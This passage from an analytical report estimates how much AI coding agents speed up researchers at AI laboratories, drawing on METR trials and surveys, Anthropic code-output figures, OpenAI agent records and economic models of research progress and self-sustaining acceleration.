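At s = 0 this is Amdahl's law. At s = 1 the exponent involves division by zero, so U is defined by its limit as s approaches 1, which is g^b. At s = 2 the formula is a weighted average, 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 = 4.5. The table gives the results for the laboratory, with b = 0.5 and g = 8.

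| s | Researcher uplift | Share of time now spent on code | Amount of code, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.78 | 11% | 1.8 times |
| 0.5 | 2.18 | 26% | 4.2 times |
| 1 | 2.83 | 50% | 8 times |
| 2 | 4.5 | 89% | 14 times |

So the same task speedup could mean that researchers are 1.8 or 4.5 times as productive. The higher value, at s = 2, requires them to spend only 11% of their time on everything except code. They would then read, discuss and plan less than a quarter as much as before, which a laboratory would notice.

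Under the square-root rule, the AI system is a better choice than another 100 people even at the lowest uplift in the table, 1.78, because doubling the staff gives an uplift of only 1.41. Matching 1.78 would take more than 200 extra people, and matching 2.83 would take 700. Hiring another 100 people would be better only if the laboratory could add them with little loss of efficiency, which would require an exponent above about 0.83.

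Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* models research in any field, not just in AI laboratories, with three similar quantities: the share of tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. The last is the hardest to observe directly, and for an AI laboratory it accounts for the whole range from 1.78 to 4.5.

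### Working backwards from Anthropic's code

A laboratory can't tell which row of the table it is in from its hourly coding speed alone, but it could if it also knew how much code it produces. In July 2026, Kwa showed that, under the same model, the amount of code can be enough on its own.

Kwa started from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per person. Like the last column of the laboratory's table, this measures the amount of code, M, rather than the hourly speedup, g. The two are related by M = g^s ÷ U^(s−1), so for any value of s he could calculate the hourly speedup and then people's uplift. He kept b at 0.5 and assumed that AI speeds up only coding.

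| s | Hourly coding speedup needed for 8 times the code | Share of time spent on code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

For any s between 0.5 and 2, the uplift is close to 2.8. With an hourly speedup of 8, the uplift would range from 2.18 to 4.5 over the same values of s.

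Output is more informative because it reflects how people choose to spend their time. If extra code can't easily replace other work, researchers shift time away from coding, so they could produce eight times as much code only if AI had made them extremely fast at it. That speedup would also free a lot of time for other work. If extra code easily replaces other work, researchers spend most of the day coding, and a modest hourly speedup is enough to explain the eightfold increase. The uplift is about the same in both cases because the larger speedup comes with less useful code.

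The near-perfect agreement is partly luck. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output*, an interactive version of the calculation, explains that the two effects almost cancel because 8 is close to e², or about 7.4. If Anthropic's code output had risen twentyfold, the same formulas would give an uplift of 3.4 at s = 0.5 and 6.0 at s = 2. That range is still narrower than the 2.7 to 10.5 that an hourly speedup of 20 would give.

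Kwa also uses the eightfold increase to rule out low values of s. If researchers originally spent half their time on code and s were 0, they could at most double their code output, however fast AI made their coding. If s were 0.3, an eightfold increase would require them to code more than a hundred times as fast and spend only 3.5% of their time on it. Kwa thinks that Anthropic's staff spend more than 17% of their time on code and that the hourly speedup is below 23, which implies that s is at least 0.5. If so, Amdahl's law understates how much AI can speed up AI research. But this conclusion depends on the new code being as useful as the old, because researchers could merge any amount of useless code even if s were 0.

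The result depends much more on b, the share of time that researchers spent on code before AI, than on s. At s = 1, a share of 30% would give an uplift of 1.9 and a share of 70% would give 4.3, a far wider range than plausible values of s produce. Kwa uses a rough figure of 50% for b and says a more thorough analysis should vary it.

### Whether the new code is worth as much

AI probably speeds up work on low-stakes code more than work on high-stakes code. Kwa therefore assumed that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, so if low-stakes code is written 8 times faster, high-stakes code is written twice as fast. If low-stakes code took up between 30% and 90% of coding time before AI, the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

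A bigger problem is that AI may use more lines to do the same thing. Kwa's only direct evidence is METR's early-2025 trial with open-source developers, ten of whom completed tasks both with and without AI. These ten added 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). If Anthropic's code is wordier by the same factor, the real increase is about 4.4 times (8 ÷ 1.83), and the uplift is between 1.84 and 2.08.

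Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than a factor of two. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of this period, and the newer models don't seem to be much wordier than the older ones, so most of the later growth must have another cause. But he cautions that if AI writes code so fast that nobody has time to read it, the code could become more bloated as the speedup grows.

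Some of the new code may hardly matter. Kwa argues that it must be worth something, because researchers chose to spend time on it. If AI makes a researcher 25 times as fast at building a minor tool, and the researcher builds it instead of writing important code by hand, each line of the tool should be worth at least 1/25 as much as a line of the important code. This assumes that researchers spend their time sensibly. They may not, because writing code with AI is often more fun than writing it used to be, as Kwa notes.

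A change in who counts as a contributor could also distort the figure. Anthropic counts everyone who has merged code in the past twelve months, so the average would rise if people who rarely coded had stopped. Kwa thinks this is unlikely. If salespeople had instead started to code, they would probably have lowered the average, and the increase among researchers would be larger than eightfold.

The assumption that AI helps only with code makes the estimate too low. If AI also made the other half of the work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift at s = 1 would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Overall, Kwa thinks coding agents alone have probably more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's researchers, with a central estimate of about 2.5 times.

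He presents this as his own opinion, and says that others at METR disagree and that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did. His colleague Nate Rush agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible but objects to drawing such a strong conclusion from one measure. Rush points out that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic is producing only about 2.5 times as much real code. At s = 1, that would make the uplift about 1.6.

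Other forecasters also give lower estimates. In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI makes software engineers at leading companies twice as fast. If coding is half of a researcher's job, this gives an uplift of 1.4 from coding at s = 1. The same update reports that Greenblatt privately estimates an uplift of 1.7 for AI research labour overall. These estimates are based partly on surveys and trials and partly on judgement.

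Most of this disagreement is about what the extra code is worth, and counting lines can't resolve it. Anthropic could learn more by checking how much of the code is still in use a few months later, or by asking researchers which parts they would have written by hand.

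## Measuring the time saved: experiments, surveys and work records

Counting lines of code doesn't show what the code is worth or how long it would have taken to write without AI. Researchers have tried to measure the time saved more directly by running experiments with and without AI, asking people about their work, and examining companies' records. Their results range from a slowdown to a fourfold gain. AI improved a great deal between the earliest and latest measurements, and the methods also measure different things.

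### A trial in which AI slowed people down

In early 2025, METR ran the randomised trial mentioned at the start of this report, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed real bugs and features they wanted to work on in their own open-source projects. For each of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers then reported how long each task took, including time spent on any changes a reviewer asked for.

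Listing the tasks in advance prevents AI from changing what counts as a task. This turned out to matter. With AI, developers wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take, but they also took 19% longer. They therefore wrote about 24% more lines per hour of actual work (1.47 ÷ 1.19), and a study that counted lines would have reported a gain. (Kwa's higher figure for wordiness, 1.83, comes from the same trial by a different calculation.)

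Nobody had predicted the slowdown:

| | Change in time per task when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' prediction | 38% less |
| Developers' prediction | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% more) |

Taking 19% longer means working at 0.84 times normal speed (1 ÷ 1.19), while a 20% saving would mean working at 1.25 times. The developers therefore overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

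The participants didn't have to use AI even when the coin flip allowed it. If they had used it only where it saved time, being allowed to use it could hardly have slowed them down. So they must often have misjudged when it would help, or accepted a delay because AI made the work less tiring, as some of them said it did.

Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to spend time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code.

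The conditions were also hard for AI. The projects were ten years old on average and had over a million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for about five years. They knew things about their projects that nobody had written down, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code. The developers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the result is weak evidence about AI in late 2026.

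### Why METR had to change the design

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. By February 2026, METR (2026) had concluded that the data did not reliably show how much AI was helping.

Tasks took the ten returning developers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These are speedups of about 1.22 and 1.04, but both intervals include no effect.

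The main problem was selection. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer said he avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty.

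One such task can greatly change the result. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 2 hours without AI and 1.8 hours with it, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 18.2 with it, so AI makes the developer 2.1 times as fast. If the developer holds back the long task from the trial, the measured speedup is only 1.1 times.

Random assignment can't correct this, because it happens only after a task enters the trial. Some developers also dropped tasks they were assigned to do without AI, including one who finished none of their no-AI tasks.

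Timing the tasks had also become difficult, because a developer who starts an AI agent on one task often works on another while waiting. If she supervises two agents for an hour and reports an hour for each task, the trial records two hours of work when only one has passed.

METR thinks that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that the raw estimates are probably too low. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR says the data suggest a "material acceleration", but it regards them as very weak evidence about the size of the improvement.

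An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found speedups between 5% and 25% depending on the tasks and developers, compared with about 6% overall. The combined estimate was 20% under assumptions chosen to favour high speedups. This gives some idea of how much selection might matter, but reweighting the data can't show how long the missing tasks would have taken.

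METR has considered several other designs. In its pilot comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, everyone had to do the same task, so nobody could hold back tasks that suited AI. But the result depends on whether the experimenter's task resembles the work people would have chosen. Another option is to assign each person to use AI for everything or for nothing. This removes the incentive to hold back particular tasks, but it makes people who rely on AI even less likely to sign up, and the estimate is less precise for the same number of participants.

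### Asking people how much AI helps

Surveys avoid most of these difficulties because respondents don't have to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. But when METR asked about the value of their work, the median respondent said AI made it 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question.

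The difference between speed and value comes largely from tasks that people would never have done without AI. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long to build by hand. Without AI, the same work would have taken 156 hours (36 + 120), so the researcher can truthfully claim to be 3.9 times as fast. But if the website is only as useful as 6 hours of the researcher's other work, the value of the week has risen from 40 to 42 hours' worth of other work, or by 5%.

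The speedup also depends on which list of tasks the researcher has in mind. Without AI, the researcher would have skipped the website and spent the 4 hours on other work. AI doesn't make any of that work faster in this example, so the speedup is 1 for the tasks the researcher would have done without AI and 3.9 for the tasks they did with it. Asking "how long would this have taken without AI?" encourages people to use the second list.

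Whether a developer would have done a task without AI also matters for the tasks that developers held back from METR's second trial. Leaving out a twenty-hour task that AI can do in two hours makes the measured speedup too low if the developer would have done it anyway. If he would have dropped it, including it would exaggerate the time AI saves him.

METR asked about value in three ways. It asked how many months it would have taken to produce equally valuable work without AI, which is close to asking for researcher uplift. It also asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement, which is close to asking for parallel uplift. Finally, it asked what fraction of the value the respondent would have produced without AI.

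The answers weren't very consistent with each other. Under the square-root rule, doubling speed would be equivalent to having four copies, yet the answers about copies weren't clearly larger than those about months. The answers about the fraction of value should have matched those about months, but they also differed noticeably. People may have been giving a general impression of how useful AI is, whatever the exact question.

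Anthropic staff reported in a Slack poll of 130 people that Mythos Preview, the model released in April 2026, made them roughly four times as productive. The results are in the system card, the document in which Anthropic describes the model's abilities and risks. The fourfold figure is higher than those in METR's survey, and closer to the 3 for speed than to the 1.4 to 2 for value. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys estimate how long their current tasks would take without AI, including websites and dashboards they would never have built otherwise. Mythos Preview may also have been more useful than the tools that most of METR's respondents had.

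Answers also run high because people are bad at imagining how long work would have taken them without AI. METR's survey respondents estimated in retrospect that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. That is close to the 1.25-fold speedup that developers in METR's first trial believed AI gave them while it was slowing them down. The respondents were different people doing different work, so their estimate could be right, but their confidence is poor evidence that it is.

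METR looked more closely at seven people who had answered 10 or more to at least two of the value questions. It could examine public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others' descriptions of what AI could do seemed doubtful. One person appeared to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought this had increased the quantity of output more than its value.

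The sample probably also includes too many enthusiasts. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email took the survey, and respondents who used AI more reported larger gains. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They knew about the 2025 trial, which may have made them more accurate or just more cautious.

A survey can still show change if people make similar errors each time. METR's respondents estimated that the value of their work with AI was 1.3 times its value without AI in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027. But they gave all three answers at once, and someone who expects AI to keep improving may adjust their memory of the past to match. METR would like to survey the same people again to compare their forecast for March 2027 with what they report then.

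### What OpenAI's records show

AI companies can observe what their agents do, so they don't have to rely on anyone's memory. OpenAI published estimates in November 2026, based on its own records, that the share of research tasks agents completed on their own had risen from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% over the same months for tasks of four to eight hours.

These hours are estimates of how long a person would have taken. In an earlier post, from September, OpenAI said that an AI system classifies the sessions as successes or failures, and that the published graphs leave out those with uncertain outcomes. If the uncertain sessions failed more often than the others, the published success rates are too high.

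Researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents, and OpenAI warns that changes in these choices may explain part of the rise, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Suppose researchers asked agents only to monitor training runs (79% success) or to write the code that runs finished models (25%), and monitoring grew from 20% of requests to 60%. The overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% even if the agents had not improved. The success rate could also understate the agents' improvement, because researchers who trust them more may give them harder work.

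A success rate doesn't measure time saved either, because people spend time on the failures. If a task would take a researcher three hours, and the researcher has to start from scratch whenever the agent fails, the average saving is the success rate times three hours, minus the time spent writing instructions and checking the result.

| Time spent on instructions and checking | Average saving at 23% success | Average saving at 46% success |
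|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 11 minutes | 53 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 19 minutes lost | 23 minutes |

So doubling the success rate could increase the saving almost fivefold, or turn a loss into a gain. OpenAI's success rates don't include the time spent on checking, which can be considerable. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work an agent appears to have finished may contain mistakes that take a person a long time to fix. A failed attempt may still be useful, though, because a researcher who rescues an agent halfway through doesn't have to start from scratch. According to OpenAI's September post, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention.

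Agent use by OpenAI's researchers has grown even faster, according to the company. By October, agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days' worth of work per researcher per day, up from 0.5 in May. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day, and the top tenth each used about $23,000 worth or more. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day would come to $600,000 a year.

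Spending this much suggests that the agents save some time, but it doesn't measure how much, because an agent that runs all night on a failed experiment adds as much to the total as one that solves the problem. The list price is also presumably higher than what it costs OpenAI to run the agents.

Some savings don't appear in any task record. The September post reports that researchers were posting fewer questions in one of OpenAI's main internal channels for technical help. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments had noticed falling attendance, and one had stopped holding them. When an agent answers such a question, it saves time for both the person who asked and the expert who would otherwise have answered.

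### What researchers would give up to keep their agents

OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep access to the most advanced coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian-language news report.

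If a team would give up at most 40% of its people in exchange for agents, then 60 people with agents are worth about as much as 100 without them. That is a parallel uplift of about 1.7 (100 ÷ 60). Under the square-root rule, this is equivalent to making each researcher only 1.3 times as fast.

That is far below what people report when asked how productive they are. A researcher who believed that having agents was equivalent to having four times as many people should be willing to give up 75% of the team. Under the square-root rule, one who believed that agents made everyone four times as fast should be willing to give up 94%.

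The conversion may give too low a figure. Respondents may be reluctant to say that they would do without most of their colleagues, and a team that lost half its members would need more than three months to reorganise. Respondents might also have assumed that they would keep older AI tools, in which case the answer measures only the advantage of the newest ones. But the figure could also be too high. Anyone choosing whom to lose would start with the least productive people, so 40% of the headcount might do much less than 40% of the work. The choice was also hypothetical, so respondents may have overstated how many colleagues they would give up.

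This question is useful because it makes people compare AI with something whose value they know from experience. It also avoids the problem of tasks that nobody would have done without AI, because a team has no reason to give up a colleague for work it doesn't need, such as an extra dashboard.

In a separate poll, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024, Infobae reports. The result does not show how much more they valued the newest model.

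### How much research Claude "leads"

Anthropic publishes an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". This share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude does this work under human supervision, so "leading" is a lower standard than working alone.

Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which let it rate far more work than people could read and apply the same standard each month. But a model might overrate work by models like itself, which would make the index too high throughout. The rise from 1% to 26% is too large for a constant bias to explain. A change in the rater would be more worrying, because it could distort the trend. Researchers outside the company could check for both problems by rating a random sample of the work themselves.

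Even if the 26% is accurate, it could mean very different time savings. If Claude took over 26% of the work that people used to do and needed no supervision, people would have only 74% as much to do and could finish the original workload 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). If Claude leads projects that nobody would otherwise have started, people save no time, though the company gets more research. Supervision would reduce the saving in the first case and make it negative in the second. The index also excludes any help that Claude gives with the remaining 74%, and that help might save more time than the projects Claude leads.

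OpenAI's staff describe a similar division of labour. Those who worked on later training and safety monitoring for two recent models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, attributed all the main ideas they named to people. Those who worked on the initial training said they had developed some ideas in conversation with an agent, but only for the newer model.

### Counting what people finish

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of output. It comes from a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their productivity within a year. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers and measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that the company accepts into its shared code. By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44.3 a month, 2.09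 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2.

Other things changed at the company over that period. To try to isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change among other developers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Only about 12% came immediately, and the rest came as developers used AI more.

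The size of the effect depends heavily on the statistical method. Two methods that compare AI users only with developers who had not yet started gave increases of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate the effect because they attribute the rapid growth of early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI. That growth may well have come from AI, since new models reached everyone at about the same time, but the data can't separate AI's effect from that of other changes in the period.

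A target gives people a reason to produce more pull requests without doing more work, for example by splitting them up. That doesn't seem to have happened. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of bug fixes and new features grew faster than the total number of pull requests. Developers worked slightly more days, but this explains at most a fifth of the gain.

Some of the work moved to reviewers, who each had to handle twice as many pull requests. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and commented on 21%, down from 39%, while AI reviewed 84%. The company's developers thus produced more partly because people checked less of their work. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but poorly understood code could take longer than the period measured to cause problems.

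Output also rose much more in newer code, by 44% in projects created since 2022 compared with 12% in older ones, a rise too small to distinguish from chance. This fits METR's finding that AI helped least in large, mature projects. AI laboratories have both kinds of code, because researchers write new scripts for each experiment but run them on shared systems built up over years. The company was, according to He and colleagues, an unusually favourable setting, with no limits on how much AI its developers could use.

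Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. If the same group had both gains, each release would have involved more than twice as much coding activity as before (2.8 / 1.3 ≈ 2.2).

The more likely explanation is that writing code was only one of the things holding up a release. Testing, deciding what to build and coordinating with others still took time. Releases may instead have become larger or better, so that counting them understates the gain, but more people should then want to use the software, and the downloads don't show this. For a research laboratory, the equivalent of a release might be an improvement that researchers adopt in the next model, and counting those would be more informative than counting pull requests.

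### From these measurements to total research time

Total research time saved is the time people would have needed, without AI, for the research they would have done anyway, minus the time they now spend on it. Experiments, surveys and work records each provide only some of the data needed to calculate this.

| Method | What it can establish | What is missing for a total |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Whether AI changed the time spent on the tasks in the trial | Tasks people hold back, work other than coding, and reviewers' time |
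| Survey | How much people think AI helps with their whole job | A check on what they would have done without it |
| Agent records | How much agents do and how often they succeed | Time spent supervising, and which tasks people would have done anyway |
| Output counts | Whether people finish more | The value of each item, and costs passed on to colleagues |

Coding trials can miss a large part of a researcher's job. Suppose that the speedup of 1.22 for METR's returning developers were exactly right and also held for AI researchers who spend half their time on code. If faster coding couldn't replace any of their other work, the speedup for the whole job would be 1.10, by Amdahl's law. AI might also save time on reading or planning, which a coding trial doesn't measure.

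METR has suggested an experiment in which researchers would ask people how much they would need to be paid to give up their AI tools for a month, and some of them would actually lose the tools. People would then have a reason to answer carefully, and the researchers could compare the work of those who lost AI with that of those who kept it. METR would prefer to ask employers, since they receive most of the benefit when staff work faster. An employer could also assign whole teams to keep or lose the tools, so that the comparison would include time spent reviewing work and helping colleagues, and individuals could not opt out. If the answers from OpenAI's staff are right, a team there that lost its agents for the month would do about as much work as a team with 40% fewer people that kept them.

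## From faster researchers to faster progress

When researchers work faster, their field speeds up by less than they do, because their experiments still need computing power and improvements get harder to find once researchers have made the easy ones.

In the hypothetical laboratory, AI gives the researchers an uplift of 2.83 if extra code can replace other work moderately well (an elasticity of substitution, s, of 1). How much faster does the laboratory make progress with the same computers as before?

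### Faster researchers, same computers

Greenblatt suggests a rough rule, which Kwa uses in his analysis of Anthropic's code:

research speedup = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45.

The laboratory's compute hasn't increased, so the second factor is 1 and the speedup is 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. To make progress twice as fast, the laboratory would need an uplift of about 3.5.

The rule also narrows the range of answers for the laboratory, which depended on how easily code replaces other work:

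| s | Researcher uplift | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.78 | 1.37 |
| 0.5 | 2.18 | 1.54 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.29 |

Kwa uses the rule to explain an apparent conflict between his estimate and Anthropic's. He thinks coding agents have more than doubled researchers' productivity at the company. But in the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that the gains from AI were "well short of" a lasting doubling in its pace of progress. Both can be true because, under the rule, an uplift of 2.83 isn't enough to double progress. Kwa's explanation is a guess, because Anthropic hasn't published how it made its estimate.

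The exponents 0.55 and 0.45 are Greenblatt's judgement, but spending data offer a rough check. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its research budget as effectively as possible, each input's exponent equals its share of the spending. If compute's exponent were larger than its share, the company could make more progress by moving money from salaries to compute.

They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models, which suggests an exponent of one third for the number of researchers. Under the square-root rule, an uplift of 2.83 is worth eight times as many researchers, and 8^(1/3) is 2, a little above Greenblatt's 1.77. Applying the one third directly to the uplift would give only 1.41. Redwood Research's guess that a fourfold uplift makes progress 1.75 times as fast implies an exponent of 0.4 on the uplift, which would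 give a result between 1.41 and 2. So the same laboratory might progress 1.4 to 2 times as fast, depending on the exponent.

Running AI agents also takes computing power, some of which the laboratory could otherwise use for experiments. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If the hypothetical laboratory gave its agents a fifth of its experimental compute, its progress multiplier would fall from 1.77 to 1.60 (1.77 × 0.8^0.45).

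In practice AI companies keep buying computers. Kwa says compute is tripling every year, which under the rule multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year. If compute grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, research input would be 5.1 times as large. AI would account for a factor of 2, and the new computers for the rest. A company's research can therefore speed up a great deal while its progress multiplier stays modest.

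### Can labour replace compute?

Researchers who are short of compute can think harder about which experiments to run, test ideas on smaller models, or write more efficient code. Greenblatt's rule assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute. The table shows the results at other elasticities if compute stays fixed and labour and compute keep their weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

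| Researcher uplift | Progress multiplier at elasticity 0.5 | At elasticity 1 | At elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.83 | 1.55 | 1.77 | 1.89 |
| 10 | 1.98 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 2.20 | 12.6 | 35 |

The elasticity hardly matters at the laboratory's uplift of 2.83. But at an uplift of 100, which a company might get from millions of artificial researchers, progress could be roughly twice as fast or 35 times as fast, depending on the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, the multiplier cannot exceed 2.22 (1 ÷ 0.45), however much labour is added.

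The evidence doesn't show which column is right. In 2025, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from changes in the relative price of labour and compute. When compute gets cheaper compared with researchers, a company will buy much more compute per researcher if it can easily replace one with the other, but not if it needs them in fixed proportions. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both economists, call the findings inconclusive.

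Poor data are part of the problem. It is also unclear whether larger models require larger experiments. If researchers can trust only experiments run at close to the final model's scale, each experiment needs more compute as models grow, and a given stock of chips supports fewer useful ones.

A company could find out more by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest replacing some of the people with AI agents, or just asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

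The managers' answers would help estimate the elasticity, because it affects how the gains in the three cases relate to each other. Suppose that doubling both inputs doubles progress. With Greenblatt's exponents, doubling only the researchers gives 1.46 times the progress and doubling only the compute gives 1.37 times, and these gains multiply to exactly 2. At an elasticity of 0.5, the gains are 1.38 and 1.29, which multiply to only 1.78, because each input is less useful without more of the other. Managers would be guessing, but they have experience asking for more people or more chips.

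### Ideas get harder to find

Even if a company gets more of both inputs, its progress may not stay faster. Cunningham and colleagues start from a standard economic model of innovation, in which researchers improve a stock of technology, A. For AI, A is algorithmic efficiency. If A doubles, a company can train an equally capable model with half the compute. The model's equation for yearly improvement is

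improvement in A = L^λ × A^(1−β),

where L is research effort. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = L^λ ÷ A^β.

The exponent λ discounts effort that is added all at once, as in the conversion from more researchers to faster ones. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, the same effort produces the same percentage growth every year. If β is above 0, growth slows as A rises unless research effort keeps rising.

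The ratio λ ÷ β, which Cunningham and colleagues call the return to research, is easier to estimate than either exponent. When growth is steady, it equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort (both on a logarithmic scale). They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year, which gives a return of 1.

Suppose a whole field's research effort is multiplied once by 1.77, while its staff and computers keep growing at their usual rate. If λ and β are both 1, progress is at first 1.77 times as fast as it would have been without the gain. The speedup then fades because the field uses up the easier ideas sooner, falling to 1.17 times after a year and 1.05 times after two. The field keeps a lead of about six months, because that is how long algorithmic efficiency normally takes to grow by a factor of 1.77.

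To keep progress twice as fast, research effort would have to grow ninefold every year instead of threefold. If the extra growth had to come from AI making researchers faster, Greenblatt's exponent implies that researcher uplift would have to increase about sevenfold every year. A progress multiplier therefore describes a particular moment, and a forecaster can't assume it will hold for the next decade.

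### When the acceleration feeds itself

AI could provide that growth if better algorithms led to AI systems that were better at research, and those systems found still better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress gets faster as AI improves, even if companies add no people or computing power.

Their September 2026 calibration measures AI capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They find that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least about 15%. The figure follows from three steps:

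1. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, the best models gain about 4.5 points. (The general formula is 6.5 points times the natural logarithm of the improvement.)
2. Ideas are now harder to find. With a return to research of 1, it takes twice the research effort to keep algorithms improving at the same percentage rate.
3. The 4.5 points must therefore double research effort, which works out at about 15% per point (1 ÷ 6.5).

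Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate, from reports of how much AI helps engineers, that each point has added about 9% to research effort since the first coding agents. At that rate, 4.5 points make research effort about 1.5 times as large, but the loop needs it to double. Companies would still have to add people or computing power to keep progress from slowing. However, they think the percentage has been rising, and their model doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

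**Which inputs are guesses.** The 15% is sensitive to the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, on which published estimates disagree:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Required gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

The tenfold estimate counts improvements at every stage of making a model, while the threefold one covers only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage. Another published estimate for the whole process is only 3.5-fold. If the tenfold figure is right, the required gain is below 9% and the acceleration may already be self-sustaining.

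The growth rate of research effort is partly an assumption. Staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. But companies don't publish how much they spend on running AI agents for research, so Cunningham and colleagues couldn't include that spending. If total effort had grown fivefold a year instead of threefold, the required gain would be about 23%.

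They consider the 6.5 their best-measured input, though it relies on the assumption that a better algorithm is worth as much as extra training compute at any scale. The 9% is much weaker because it depends on people's reports of their own productivity, and it could easily be wrong by enough to reverse the conclusion.

**Growth spurts.** A self-sustaining acceleration could also be brief. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times as efficient, training as a whole becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Further improvements to that process can't raise the total gain above a factor of 2, because the other process still uses as much compute as before. Some algorithms also have a natural limit. Software that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can get at most twice as fast.

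However, the 15% condition leaves out revenue. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, which make AI better still. Progress could therefore keep accelerating even if better algorithms alone were not enough to sustain the acceleration.

### Working backwards from the models

Forecasters can avoid most of these exponents by starting from observed progress. They measure how fast a company's models have improved, compare this with an earlier period, and then estimate how much of the difference is due to AI.

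Anthropic does this with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. The method has three steps:

1. Give each model a score on the index and plot the scores against time.
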